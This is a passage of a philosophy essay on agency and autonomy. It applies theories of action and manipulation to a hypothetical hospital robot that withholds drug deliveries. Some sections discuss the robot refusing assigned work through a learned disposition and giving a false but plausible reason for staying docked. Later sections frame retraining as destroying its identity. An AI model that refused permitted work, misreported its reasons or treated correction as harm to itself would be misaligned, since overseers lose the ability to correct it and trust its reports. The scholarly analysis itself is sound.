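John Basl and Ronald Sandler argue that artefacts do have such a good. In their example, sunlight is good for a maple tree and acid rain is bad for it, even though the tree can't care about either. They explain this by natural selection, which organised the tree's parts towards certain ends, so that whatever helps the tree achieve those ends is good for it. People also select the parts of artefacts for their effects. A thermos has a lid because lids keep drinks hot. Since Basl and Sandler think this kind of organisation is enough to give the tree a good of its own, they accept that the thermos has one too.

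Basl and Sandler answer the objection that the thermos only has ends because we do. They imagine a couple who use genetics and upbringing to make their child want to be a musician. The parents' intentions explain why she has this goal, but it is still her goal. They add that people bred some dogs to catch rats, and that breaking such a dog's leg would be bad for the dog as well as for its owner. These examples are less helpful than they seem, because we may be responding to the child's desire to play music and the dog's ability to suffer, and the thermos has neither. Basl and Sandler also mention blueberry bushes, which people have bred for better fruit and which grow poorly in alkaline soil. This example doesn't depend on a mind, but blueberries were living plants with needs before anyone bred them, and the thermos has no such past.

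In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl uses the comparison with artefacts against biocentrists, who believe that all living things matter morally. He thinks selection is the only way to explain how a plant could have a good of its own. Biocentrists must therefore either reject this explanation and give up their view, or accept it and grant moral status to artefacts too, which he thinks nobody will want to do. Some people will take this as a reason to deny that plants have a good of their own, but a biocentrist could instead look for a different explanation.

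Sune Holm's *Teleology and biocentrism* (2017) challenges Basl and Sandler's reliance on selection and examines an organisational alternative based on self-maintenance. In an earlier paper, *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology*, he argued that artificial organisms as well as natural ones can have interests on an organisational account. A living cell built in a laboratory could then have a good of its own even though it has no history of natural selection. The thermos presumably couldn't, because it does nothing to maintain itself, but a candle flame would be harder to exclude because it helps keep itself burning.

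The selection view also has odd consequences for things whose function is to destroy themselves. It seems to imply that melting is good for a fuse. Basl and Sandler could reply that some living things are organised in much the same way, but the honeybee, which is one of them, counts against their view. A honeybee usually dies after stinging a mammal, and natural selection presumably favoured the sting because it protects the colony. It is hard to believe that the bee benefits from stinging successfully, so even in a living thing, doing what selection favoured can be different from faring well.

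If selection during training could give the delivery robot a good of its own, what is good for it would depend on the ten allergy runs. Training away its disposition to withhold would harm the robot if the scoring program had rewarded withholding in those runs, and benefit it if the program had rewarded delivering. It is hard to believe that the robot has anything at stake in this. Mogensen's argument that a being without feelings can't be benefited or harmed would explain why, though the disposition could still have a function.

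## When a machine's output is an action

An output can be an autonomous action only if it is an action. A parked car doesn't stay where it is autonomously, because staying put isn't something the car does. The same may also be true of a robot that stays at its dock. Anyone applying Buss's condition to a machine therefore first has to show which of its outputs, if any, are actions.

### Davidson's climber

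On the causal theory of action, which Donald Davidson made standard in the 1960s, a movement is an action because of what caused it. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes the cause of an intentional action as a mental state that rationalises it, or shows why it made sense. Suppose Leo raises his arm at a meeting because he wants a motion to pass and believes that this is how to vote for it. He acts, because his desire and belief both cause the movement and make sense of it. If a cramp had jerked his arm up, he wouldn't have acted, even if the chairman had counted his vote.

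Davidson noticed that this isn't enough. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. His want and belief have caused the movement they would rationalise, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call such a route from reasons to movement a deviant causal chain.

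Something similar could happen to the robot when its battery is low and it ranks recharging above every delivery. The long ranking calculation overheats a chip, and a safety switch cuts the power to the wheels. The robot stays at the dock, as its ranking favoured, and the ranking process caused it to stay. But the robot is not acting when it stays there, any more than a stalled car is.

Davidson said reasons must cause an action "in the right way", but he thought that trying to specify this way was hopeless and even harmful. Keil defends this pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. Magill is more specific about Davidson's climber in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, where he identifies the immediate cause of the climber's letting go as his awareness of the act he is contemplating. This seems right, because a man who was appalled by the idea and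 had no wish to drop anyone might have trembled just as much.

### Mechanisms that work as they are supposed to

Intentions are supposed to control people's hands, but something else controlled the climber's. Berent Enç based a theory of action on this idea in 2003, which Bishop sets out in a review that shares the title of Enç's book, *How We Act*. On this theory, an intention causes a matching movement in the right way if and only if the mechanism that produces the movement is working as it is supposed to. In natural agents, this means doing what natural selection favoured it for.

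Enç makes this precise by placing a requirement on each link in the chain. If a cause C leads to a movement S through an intermediate event X, the fact that X results in S must explain why C causes X. When Leo votes, his intention sends signals to his shoulder, and intentions of this kind do so because the signals raise the arm. The climber's thoughts make him nervous, but not because nervousness loosens his grip. The overheated robot fails the requirement too, since nobody made its calculations produce heat in order to keep it at the dock.

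Enç thinks that no description of the causal structure alone could replace this appeal to function. His example is an actor who has to appear nervous. On the first night, his intention to look nervous happens to make him nervous, so he looks nervous, but not intentionally. On later nights he relies on this effect, and the same causal structure is no longer deviant. Bishop isn't persuaded, because even on the later nights looking nervous is not something the actor does directly. He also points out that Enç's requirement on links seems to be a claim about structure. This second objection concerns how to classify Enç's theory, not whether it gives the right answer about the climber.

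For Enç, acting for reasons also requires deliberation. When a moth hears a high-pitched sound like a hunting bat's, it dives without comparing its options. A deliberator works out what would happen under at least two options and ranks them by her priorities. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly defines agency as the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions, and allows that artificial systems might have it. The robot in Design failure looks rather like the moth, because it detects an alarm and stays out. The other three at least compare their options. Bishop worries that Enç's model excludes acting on a strong built-in preference, as a father presumably does when he snatches his child out of the road. Enç could reply that the father acts, but not for reasons. Most people, however, would say that he had an excellent reason.

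If we count the robot's top-ranked option as its intention, the path from intention to behaviour works properly in Fault, Tampering and Learned refusal, so by Enç's test the robot acts in all three. But this result depends on starting the path at the finished ranking. If we start where the robot works out the scores, Fault fails the test, because the bad module's effect on the scores is unrelated to what the scores are for.

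Millikan uses functions to define behaviour more broadly. Roughly, an organism's behaviour is outward change that has a biological function, normally one that it performs through the organism's surroundings. A convulsion has no function, so it isn't behaviour. By an equivalent standard for machines, the robot in Fault isn't behaving. The robot in Design failure is, because its rule has the function of keeping robots out of fires, even on a morning when there is no fire. In Tampering, staying at the dock may get a function from the intruder's intention. In Learned refusal, whether it has a function depends on what training rewarded. Millikan's definition is too broad to define action, because it covers a chameleon's change of colour. But she can reply that she is defining behaviour, and that action may also require reasons.

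### Guidance

In 1978, Frankfurt objected that causal theories wrongly distinguish actions from other movements by what happened beforehand. He thought the difference depends on whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, recommends abandoning attempts to repair the causal theory and starting from Frankfurt's idea instead. The climber isn't guiding his hands when they open, so he isn't acting, whatever caused them to open.

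An agent can guide a movement without constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may leave the controls alone for a minute, but she is still guiding the car as long as she would brake or steer if it started to go wrong. Guidance doesn't require reasons either. On Frankfurt's view, a spider walking along the ground guides its own legs, but it would not be guiding them if a boy tied strings to them and moved them in the same pattern.

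The boy's strings correspond to override. None of the four histories includes an override, so we have to ask what the robot would do if something disturbed it. Suppose a porter pushes it a metre down the corridor and it rolls back to the dock. It then seems to be guiding its own position, and it could do this in all four cases, including Fault. The robot with the overheated chip would stay wherever the porter left it.

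But a thermostat also corrects for disturbances. Frankfurt was aware that guidance can belong to a mechanism inside an agent and not to the agent herself. A person's pupils widen for a purpose when the light fades, but she doesn't guide them. So we still need to know whether the robot itself corrects its position or only a docking routine inside it does. Frankfurt can answer that we recognise the difference in spiders without a theory of it, because a spider's legs move in the service of what the whole animal is doing. This answer is less helpful with a robot, because we are trying to find out whether the whole robot is doing anything.

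### Connections that a device learns

Ludwig (1993) begins *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* with the puzzle of what a person's reasons could explain if nerves and muscles fully explain why their arm moved. Fred Dretske answers that the nerve signals explain why the arm moved at that moment, while reasons help explain why the person's internal states came to cause such movements.

With a thermostat, this second kind of explanation leads back to an engineer. The thermostat has an internal state that indicates cold, and this state switches on the heating because somebody wired it to do so. An animal that learns can acquire such a connection for itself. Butlin sets out Dretske's conditions for an output to be an action:

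- The system has a type of internal state that correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
- It learns to produce outputs of this type when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

A bird that pecks at red pellets and finds them tasty can meet all three. It learns to peck when its visual system is in a certain state because that state correlates with red pellets. Dretske says the state then amounts to the bird's thinking there are red pellets in front of it.

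By this test, the robot can be acting only in Learned refusal. In Design failure a programmer made the decisive connection, and in Tampering an intruder did. In Fault, the bad module influenced the result by a route that learning didn't establish. What the robot acts on in Learned refusal depends on its training. If training taught it to withhold drugs because an internal state correlated with recorded allergies, the robot acts on something like the thought that this patient has an allergy. If the disposition is left over from an exercise about red marks, the robot acts on something like the thought that there is a red mark.

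Daniel Dennett asked why learning should matter if evolution or design can produce a connection that works just as well. The quick reply is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying on its own, and suggests adding that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it. This gives a reason to require learning, but it also means that Frankfurt's spider is not an agent if it walks purely by instinct.

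Butlin objects that Dretske's test is too easy to pass. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures by adjusting its weights to bring its outputs closer to the correct answers. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pandas, and training led them to produce the answer "panda" because of that correlation. So it meets the three conditions, but it isn't pursuing anything. In Butlin's view, it lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, because it never produces an output for the sake of what the output makes possible later.

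Reinforcement learning can create this sensitivity. One common method keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow in the long run from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it corrects the estimate in the direction of an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose the robot earns ten points for handing over a drug and none for anything else. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first run, entering the lift produces no error. Handing over the drug produces an error of 10, so its estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the error for entering the lift is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. Entering the lift now has a positive estimate because it leads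 to handing over the drug, although it has never earned a point itself.

On Butlin's view, something is an agent if and only if it produces outputs selectively as a result of learning that is sensitive to instrumental value in this way. Design failure fails this test because the decisive rule didn't come from learning, and Fault seems to fail it too. Tampering is less clear, since the robot might use what it has learned about the hospital to serve the intruder's priorities. Learned refusal passes if the robot practised whole journeys, in which each step affected what it could do next. If it instead practised separate choices to deliver or withhold, each scored at once and with no effect on the next order, it faced what researchers call a bandit problem, and Butlin denies that systems built for such problems are generally agents. It doesn't matter if the manufacturer switched off the robot's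 learning before selling it, because its outputs would still result from what it had learned.

One can object that Butlin attaches too much importance to history. Engineers could record everything a robot does and use the recordings to train a second network to give the same output in each situation. The two might behave identically, but on Butlin's view only the first would act. He replies that the first robot learned from the consequences of what it did, whereas the second only learned to match examples. People who share the intuition behind *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, that an exact copy of a person would have thoughts whatever its origin, may still want to know why this difference matters now. Butlin accepts that Swampman wouldn't be an agent at first. He adds that if we look only for reasoning at the moment of output, we can't distinguish a game-playing system trained by reinforcement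 from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning then. But we could also check whether a system's present estimates concern long-run results, without knowing its history.

### Goals that people set

Butlin holds that a machine can have goals because of how it learned. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), thinks that the goals still belong to people. She accepts that a machine can be an agent in the minimal sense proposed by Di Paolo, Barandiaran and Rohde, which involves acting according to a goal or norm. An animal's goals might be survival and reproduction, but a machine's goals come from the people who designed and approved it. The machine may set itself sub-goals, such as finding another corridor when one is blocked, but these serve a goal that people gave it.

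Popa judges a machine by the goals it is meant to serve and by other norms that it shouldn't undermine. In one of her examples, a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running around the flat, then collides with the child and injures her. The robot has served its goal but violated a norm of safety. By these standards, the delivery robot fails the hospital's goal in all four cases, but it may do better on safety in Learned refusal. Popa raises the question of agency only for machines that do more than follow fixed instructions, so it perhaps doesn't arise in Design failure. In the other cases the robot might be a minimal agent, though never one with a goal of its own. She would trace responsibility to people every time.

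Learned refusal is awkward for Popa, since nobody gave the robot the goal of withholding drugs. She could say that withholding them serves the wider goal of looking after patients. But training might just as easily have left the robot disposed to withhold drugs from patients with long surnames, which serves nobody's goal. Popa would presumably treat this as a failure of design or training, and that may be right about responsibility, her main concern. But calling it a failure doesn't identify what the robot was aiming at, because a machine can pursue a goal that isn't part of its function.

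### Reasons that a machine can give

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker and Kim (2019) count behaviour as an action if it can be explained both by biology or circuitry and by reasons the agent gives. A person may well have a reason for holding her breath to stop hiccups, but she doesn't hiccup for a reason. Her hiccups, like a mosquito's bite, have only the first kind of explanation.

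An earlier paper also titled *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (Hooker 2018) describes a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When its owner asks why, the robot explains that its mechanic found its joints starting to rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until he could apply a coating. Hooker argues that an owner who can routinely talk to the robot like this can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she could also predict its behaviour from its program.

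The delivery robot in Learned refusal would be acting by this criterion if it could give the allergy as its reason. If it has only the output of a neural network, it isn't acting, because Hooker and Kim regard such an output as a cause of behaviour, not a reason for it. In Tampering and Design failure, the robot could cite a priority or a rule, but somebody else formed its plans of action, and Hooker and Kim require an autonomous machine to form its own. In Fault, the robot has only a corrupted score, so it has no reason to give.

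But a robot could also give a reason that had nothing to do with what it did. Suppose the robot in Fault has a language program that gives plausible explanations when asked. It tells the nurse that it stayed at the dock because of the penicillin allergy. The explanation is coherent and medically sound, but false. Hooker and Kim can reply that only the true reason counts. They insist on this in their example of a self-driving ambulance. Its designer takes a general policy, using the siren to save time when there is no emergency, and disguises it as a long list of very specific instructions. But to find out whether the allergy was the robot's true reason, we have to ask whether it made any difference to what the robot did. That is a causal question, so the two kinds of explanation are less independent than they seemed.

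Hooker and Kim also conclude that unethical behaviour is never an action. Reasons explain an action only if they are coherent, and in their view the reasons for unethical behaviour aren't. Someone who lies whenever it is convenient, for instance, must suppose that everyone with the same reason also lies, but then nobody would believe the lies. It follows that a thief who spends a month planning a burglary doesn't act when he carries it out. This is an extreme version of the idea that doing something badly enough amounts to not doing it, which Buss and Westlund rejected in Othello's case.

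### Profiles and thresholds

Perhaps it is a mistake to look for a single test. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency as a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: how far it seeks out certain states and maintains them when something disturbs them.
- Autonomy: whether it starts its own behaviour, and how much it relies on learning.
- Efficacy: how far it can affect the world without anyone's help.
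- Planning: how far ahead it can work towards a goal.
- Intentionality: whether it acts for reasons. Dung thinks it is enough for this that a system has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and revise or endorse them.

The delivery robot moves drugs around a building, so it has more efficacy than a chatbot that only produces text, but it probably has little or no intentionality. On autonomy, as on Boden's first measure, the robot in Learned refusal scores higher than the one in Design failure. But the robots in Fault and Learned refusal might have had the same profile until the module went bad, so Dung's dimensions, like Boden's measures, don't determine whether a particular output is an action.

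van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object to replacing thresholds with dimensions. They see a categorical difference between having some agent-like qualities and being an agent, because we merely rely on machines, whereas we can trust agents like ourselves. Dung could reply that different kinds of treatment depend on different dimensions. A hospital that is deciding whether to leave a robot unsupervised has reason to care about its planning and efficacy, while intentionality seems more relevant to blame. This is a reasonable reply, and it removes much of the need for one threshold.

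A further problem with van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's threshold is that it requires what an agent does to be authentic, meaning that it relates back to the agent's own experience and learning and isn't the product of manipulation. This would exclude Tampering immediately, but it would also exclude a woman who robs a bank because somebody has brainwashed her, and she still robs it. If we deny that she acts, we can no longer say that she acts without governing herself.

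### Functions at two levels

Function-based theories of action threaten to have the same effect on malfunction. If an action requires everything behind it to work properly, the unwilling addict doesn't act when she takes the drug, assuming that something in her has gone wrong, and the depressed teacher never turned down her post. Their behaviour would be no more an action than a spasm is. Combined with a proper-function account of autonomy, the requirement leads to an absurd result:

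1. An output is an action only if everything that produced it was working as it is supposed to.
2. An action is non-autonomous if and only if malfunction decisively influenced the intention behind it.
3. By the first premise, malfunction never influences the intention behind an action.
4. So every action is autonomous.

A defender of Buss's account has to reject the first premise. She can do this and keep the function-based answer to the climber case by assigning functions at two levels, to the mechanisms that form intentions and to those that carry them out. An action requires the mechanisms that carry out intentions to do their job, and an autonomous action also requires the ones that form intentions to do theirs. The climber doesn't act, because his hands open without any mechanism carrying out an intention to open them. The addict does act, because she competently finds a dealer, pays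 him and takes the drug. The malfunction lies in how she came to intend to take it.

Butlin's distinction between functions and goals offers some support for this. A heart has a function but no goal. Goals belong to whole systems, because only whole systems interact with their environments over a series of outputs. A part can therefore fail in its function while the system continues to pursue a goal. If this happens in Fault, the memory module is malfunctioning but the robot is still acting.

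However, the mechanisms that form intentions can't fail completely, or there would be no intention to carry out. If the module in Fault had pushed the score for staying so high that not even a fire at the dock could have moved the robot, the comparison could have had only one result. The robot would then be more like a jammed door than an addict, since many addicts would at least wait if a police officer were watching. If a fire would have driven the robot away, there is a better case for saying that it acted. So some degree of functioning must be enough for an intention but not for autonomy, and its limits are unlikely to be sharp.

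It may also be hard to find two levels in a machine. The delivery robot scores its options and then carries out the best one, so its designers have separated the two levels. But engineers can train a single network to turn camera images directly into wheel commands, and such a network has no obvious point at which an intention is complete. We could look for an internal state that stays the same while the robot adapts its movements, for instance by taking another corridor to the dock when a door is shut. Such a state would play the role of an intention, though nobody designed it. If there is no such state, we can't say whether a fault affected forming an intention or carrying it out, so we can't tell a compulsion from a spasm.

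## Manipulation, tampering and the shaping of desires

A woman who robs a bank because somebody has brainwashed her still acts, but hardly anyone would say that she governs herself. This case is difficult for Buss because the woman may be in excellent health. If only malfunction takes autonomy away, Buss has to show that brainwashing causes a malfunction.

### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele published the best-known case of this kind in 1995. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth has thought carefully for years about how to live, and she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When he can't persuade her, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann. He also hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values and remove any that compete with them. Beth is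 now devoted to her work, and when she reflects on her new life she approves of it, just as Ann would approve of her own.

Most people think that Ann is autonomous and Beth isn't. A theory based only on their present psychology can't support that judgment, because the two women are now alike in every respect relevant to such a theory. For example, both would have desires that fit their values, and both would change course when given a good reason, if either would.

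An account of autonomy could instead look at the past, since Beth had no chance to consider the change before it happened. Taylor also imagines a subtler dean, whose team arranges Beth's mind so that she adopts Ann's way of life only after a year of critical reflection. Beth has then done all the deliberating that a theory like Valdman's could require, yet she still doesn't seem autonomous. One could object that the dean started this deliberation, but Ann's deliberation also began with influences she didn't choose, such as her upbringing.

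Mele's own theory handles this better, because it requires only that Ann's values were not compelled. She need not have done anything to them. Bales (2024) explains in *Against Willing Servitude* that Mele thinks Beth's values are compelled because hypnosis or brainwashing bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, and because she is practically unable to shed them. Ann's values also came partly from other people, but presumably she was able to question them as she grew up.

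### Losing a psychic identity

Buss explains the difference in terms of psychic identity rather than compulsion. A person's psychic identity consists of the fairly stable dispositions that make up who she is. Buss holds that an adult human being can't function even minimally well without a psychic identity that can directly influence her intentions. The brainwashers destroyed Beth's psychic identity, so she is malfunctioning when she goes to her office at dawn, and by the human flourishing condition she doesn't go autonomously.

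This also covers a cruder method, in which the dean leaves Beth's values alone and implants one desire strong enough to determine what she does. Beth keeps her identity, but it doesn't influence her decision to go to the office.

It is less clear that Beth lacks an identity after the full brainwashing, because she has Ann's values from the moment she wakes up. A disposition might count as stable at once if it would survive pressure to change, just as a wine glass is fragile as soon as it is made, even if nobody ever drops it. Beth would then have a new identity as soon as she wakes up, and Buss would have to call her autonomous. If "stable" instead means that the dispositions have lasted for some time, Beth does lack an identity at first, but Buss would then need to explain why having new dispositions is a malfunction.

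Perhaps people need time to adjust because their values guide their lives only in combination with many habits, memories and relationships. On her first morning, Beth has a diary full of walks she no longer wants to go on and friends who expect her for dinner. This explanation is plausible, although a sufficiently thorough brainwasher could presumably alter the habits and memories too.

Buss accepts that Beth may recover. In a passage that Taylor quotes, Buss holds that a manipulated person may come to have a new identity, and that "it may not be much time at all" before she does. Buss thinks the earlier intervention can't prevent her from governing herself once she has this new identity.

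Some people will find this hard to accept, since it means that the dean gets what he wanted if he just waits. But Taylor points out that if undue influence could never wear off, nobody with an overbearing upbringing could become autonomous. Suppose Beth lives for another forty years and marries someone she met in the library. Mele's theory seems to imply that her devotion to philosophy is still not her own if she still can't shed it, while Buss's implies that it is. Buss seems right about the marriage, but less clearly right about the twelve-hour days Beth spends on philosophy.

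Buss doesn't specify how long recovery takes. This isn't a serious objection by itself, because nobody can specify exactly when a child becomes an adult either. The more pressing problem is that people sometimes change quickly without any manipulation.

### A sudden change of heart

In another of Taylor's variations, Ann visits Beth one evening and argues that Beth is wasting her talent. Beth disagrees at first, but by morning she has decided that Ann is right. The change takes no longer than the brainwashing, another person brings it about, and it leaves Beth with the same devotion to work. Yet Beth surely governs herself when she goes to the office.

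Buss can point out that Beth's old identity was working throughout the night. Her respect for good arguments and whatever ambition she already had led her to change her mind, whereas the brainwashers used neither. This seems a good answer when someone reasons her way to new values.

Buss's standard is less helpful with sudden conversions. Suppose a banker hears a choir in a cathedral, loses all interest in money, and resigns that week to become a monk. Nobody manipulated him, but nothing in his previous character seems to have produced the change. By this standard, he may have lacked a working identity when he resigned, so he may not have resigned autonomously. That isn't absurd, since a friend might well advise him to wait a few months before giving his house away.

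### Agents who begin as adults

Michael McKenna challenges the assumption that Beth isn't autonomous at all. His argument, as Taylor reports it, goes roughly like this:

1. Ann, who grew up in the ordinary way, is autonomous.
2. Imagine a woman whose zygote a god designed so that she would grow up to make a particular choice. She isn't relevantly different from Ann.
3. Now imagine an adult whom a god creates in an instant, with a full set of values and memories just like Ann's. She isn't relevantly different from the woman with the designed zygote.
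4. Beth after the brainwashing isn't relevantly different from the instant adult.
5. So Beth is autonomous too.

Buss might reject the fourth step on the grounds that Beth had an identity for the brainwashers to destroy and the instant adult didn't. Taylor suggests a similar defence for Buss, saying it isn't obvious that being created from nothing contributes to malfunctioning in the way that disrupting an existing identity does.

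However, this defence fits badly with what Buss says about recovery. If only a person's present condition matters, an identity that no longer exists can't make Beth less autonomous than someone in the same condition who never had one. Buss would be more consistent if she rejected the third step and treated the two alike. Beth, the other person and Swampman would then all fail to govern themselves at first, because their dispositions would not have had time to settle, but all three might do so before long.

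### Taylor's repair

Taylor thinks Buss's appeal to health doesn't fully solve the incompleteness problem, because Buss would also have to explain how a psychic identity develops and how someone can recover one.

He borrows the explanation from Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers. They say an agent has an "evaluative scheme", made up of long-term goals, standards for assessing reasons, principles for deliberating, and the motivation to act on all of these. Children have an initial scheme, which normally develops into an evolved one. Until then, other people may interfere with it in ways that help the child become a healthy and autonomous adult. After that, an interference is acceptable only if the agent, guided by their own scheme, initiated it or allowed it after suitable deliberation.

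This gives the right results about Beth. She used her own scheme to assess Ann's arguments on the night of the visit, but the brainwashers bypassed it. The account also distinguishes Beth from the instant adult, who begins with an initial scheme. The instant adult is autonomous only in the limited sense that applies to children, though she might mature within days or even hours.

According to Taylor, an agent recovering from manipulation must use the values that survived it to assess and revise the implanted ones. This sounds like the agential sanction that Buss wanted to do without. Taylor replies that the assessment matters because it expresses the nature of a human being who is functioning well, not because it confers autonomy as an act of approval.

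That may be enough to avoid the regress, but the repair changes Buss's account more than it seems to. If recovery depends on surviving values, someone who has none left can't recover. Taylor accepts something close to this. He suggests scoring manipulations for effectiveness, perhaps 100 for the dean's and 40 for an unpleasant childhood, and setting a threshold above which recovery is impossible. Buss requires only that a new identity form. Replacing all of a victim's values might produce one sooner than replacing some of them, which could leave the victim torn between two sets. Buss and her defender therefore seem to disagree about the most thoroughly manipulated people.

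### Robots that engineers have given their goals

People are rarely manipulated as thoroughly as Beth, but engineers are responsible for nearly everything in a robot. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that this would prevent robots from being autonomous even if they had consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values.

Hakli and Mäkelä start from Ann and Beth, and argue that engineering a robot's capacities is closer to what the brainwashers did to Beth than to the way people ordinarily acquire theirs. They cite another of Mele's cases, in which a devil creates an agent with attitudes that it can't shed. The devil hasn't bypassed the agent's control over its mental life, because there was no agent yet. Mele still counts these attitudes as compelled, and they think a robot is in the same position. A robot won't act or even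 learn without an objective, so engineers have to supply one, such as a reward function to maximise. The robot can't shed this objective, which guides everything it learns later. Its actions are therefore rooted in a compelled attitude, however unpredictable they become.

Hakli and Mäkelä contrast this with a man whose tyrannical father brings him up to be a soldier. He kills for a living, has a crisis after a couple of years, gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that anyone could tell this story about a robot. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä 2019), they again conclude that products of engineering lack the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. They add that a robot couldn't share responsibility as a member of a group with human beings either.

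Their argument may rule out autonomy in people too. Following Mele, they hold that an attitude can be compelled even if no agent instilled it. Evolution gave human beings desires for food and warmth that they can't shed, and these desires guide much of what a baby learns. Bales suggests that people can be autonomous despite such desires because they also have many others that they can shed or that developed in legitimate ways. A sufficiently complex robot could likewise be autonomous despite having some engineered goals.

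A reward function is also probably not one of the robot's attitudes. The delivery robot earned its points from a scoring program during training, and it would go on delivering drugs if the manufacturer deleted that program. The argument could instead concern the dispositions that training produced. But a robot that can no longer learn may be unable to shed those dispositions, while one that keeps learning throughout its life might change as much as the mercenary did.

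Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, rejects the conclusion more generally, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility. Buss would presumably reject the premise about history, since she holds that even a brainwashed human can become autonomous without undoing the brainwashing.

### Willing servants

Engineers might one day build machines that matter morally and want only to serve people. *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) describes an imaginary butler, Robo-Jeeves, who would gladly burn off his legs to make you smile. He also agrees with the political views of whoever is logged in as his owner.

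Steve Petersen has argued that it would not be wrong to create servants who enjoyed their work, if their desires were strong and coherent enough to survive good reasoning. Maciej Musiał takes a much stricter view. According to Bales, Musiał holds that deliberately choosing a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy.

Bales takes a position between these views. He doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him, and he thinks it can be acceptable to choose a being's goals with its flourishing in mind, as long as the being has plenty of freedom to decide how to pursue it. But he argues that creating willing servants would impair their autonomy in two ways.

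The servant Jeeves wants to vacuum only because his owner wants a clean floor, and all his desires depend on his owner's in this way. Bales compares him to Thomas Hill's deferential wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. Unlike Jeeves, she still has some independent desires. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that Jeeves inherits his owner's mistakes. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, Jeeves must do the same.

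The other concerns how the servants came to exist. Bales holds that an outside influence on someone's desires is illegitimate when it shows a lack of respect for her agency, and that creating someone to be your tool is a clear example. The laws of physics also shape people's desires, but their influence involves no disrespect.

The argument about respect has a strange consequence. Suppose a company designs a robot to love vacuuming because this will be profitable, and a freak accident in another factory produces an identical robot. The argument implies that only the company's robot has had its autonomy impaired, even though the company's motives make no difference to how either robot now decides what to do. Bales can answer that autonomy is partly a matter of how people stand in relation to each other, as Joseph Raz held, and he openly assumes a theory on which relationships and history count.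 Those who reject this assumption may prefer Bartek Chomanski's diagnosis. Chomanski concedes that the servants might be autonomous on some plausible theories, and that creating them might do more good than harm. He still thinks it would be wrong, because the designers would show the vice of manipulativeness by being too willing to arrange someone else's choices.

Buss's account is compatible with Chomanski's. The robot that loves vacuuming has a stable character, and nobody destroyed an earlier character to replace it with this one. If nothing else is wrong with the robot, it vacuums autonomously, even if its makers behaved badly. Jeeves is harder to classify because his disposition to defer never changes, but his politics may change every time somebody logs in. Buss doesn't explain which of these determines whether he has a stable identity.

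Schwitzgebel and Garza describe two cases that seem to test directly whether history matters. Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft built in orbit, begins its life by plunging joyfully towards the Sun on a three-day scientific mission that will destroy it. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to robot school, considers other careers, and eventually chooses the same mission for the same reasons. The two may by then be identical except for their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more autonomously, and they recommend giving any machine with a human-like capacity for reflection a real opportunity to explore and change its values.

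The recommendation is sensible, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of history, because the two probes also differ in their present psychology. Second Probe remembers other ways of living and knows what it is giving up. If the engineers gave Sun Probe false memories of the school and the other careers, history would be the only difference left. Some people would still think Sun Probe was less autonomous, but the intuition would probably be weaker.

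### Four ways to change what a robot does

Hospital staff can change what a delivery robot does by retraining it or just by telling it to do something else. To compare such interventions by Buss's standard, suppose that a later model of the robot can act, and that having a working psychic identity is part of its functioning minimally well. Her remarks about human beings then suggest the following:

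| Intervention | Effect on the robot's settled dispositions | Autonomous straight afterwards? | Autonomous later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | It has none yet | No | Yes, once some settle |
| Retraining that replaces its priorities | Destroys them | No | Yes, once new ones settle |
| Tampering that replaces its priorities | Destroys them | No | Yes, once new ones settle |
| An ordinary instruction | Leaves them in control | Yes | Yes |

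Each account gives the same answer for retraining as for tampering because the authority of the person who intervenes makes no direct difference. Suppose an authorised hospital technician had made the same changes to the robot's priorities, on the same night, as the intruder in Tampering. The robot would have been in the same condition the next morning, and that condition is what matters for Buss. Haji and Cuypers would ask whether the robot's own evaluative scheme had allowed the change, and the hospital's permission would not count as the robot's.

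Whether the person giving an instruction has authority also makes no direct difference to whether the robot acts on it autonomously. When a nurse orders a drug, she gives the robot something to consider, and its existing dispositions determine how it responds. The same is true if an impostor phones the robot and pretends to be the nurse, because on Buss's account the robot's ignorance of the deception doesn't take away its autonomy. The robot could therefore act autonomously on a fraudulent order and non-autonomously after retraining that the hospital had properly approved.

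If the hospital trained away only the disposition to withhold drugs from patients with allergies, most of the robot's identity would survive, and it would deliver other drugs as autonomously as before. But the first time it took penicillin to an allergic patient, the newly implanted desire might alone determine what it did, like the single desire that the cruder dean gave Beth.

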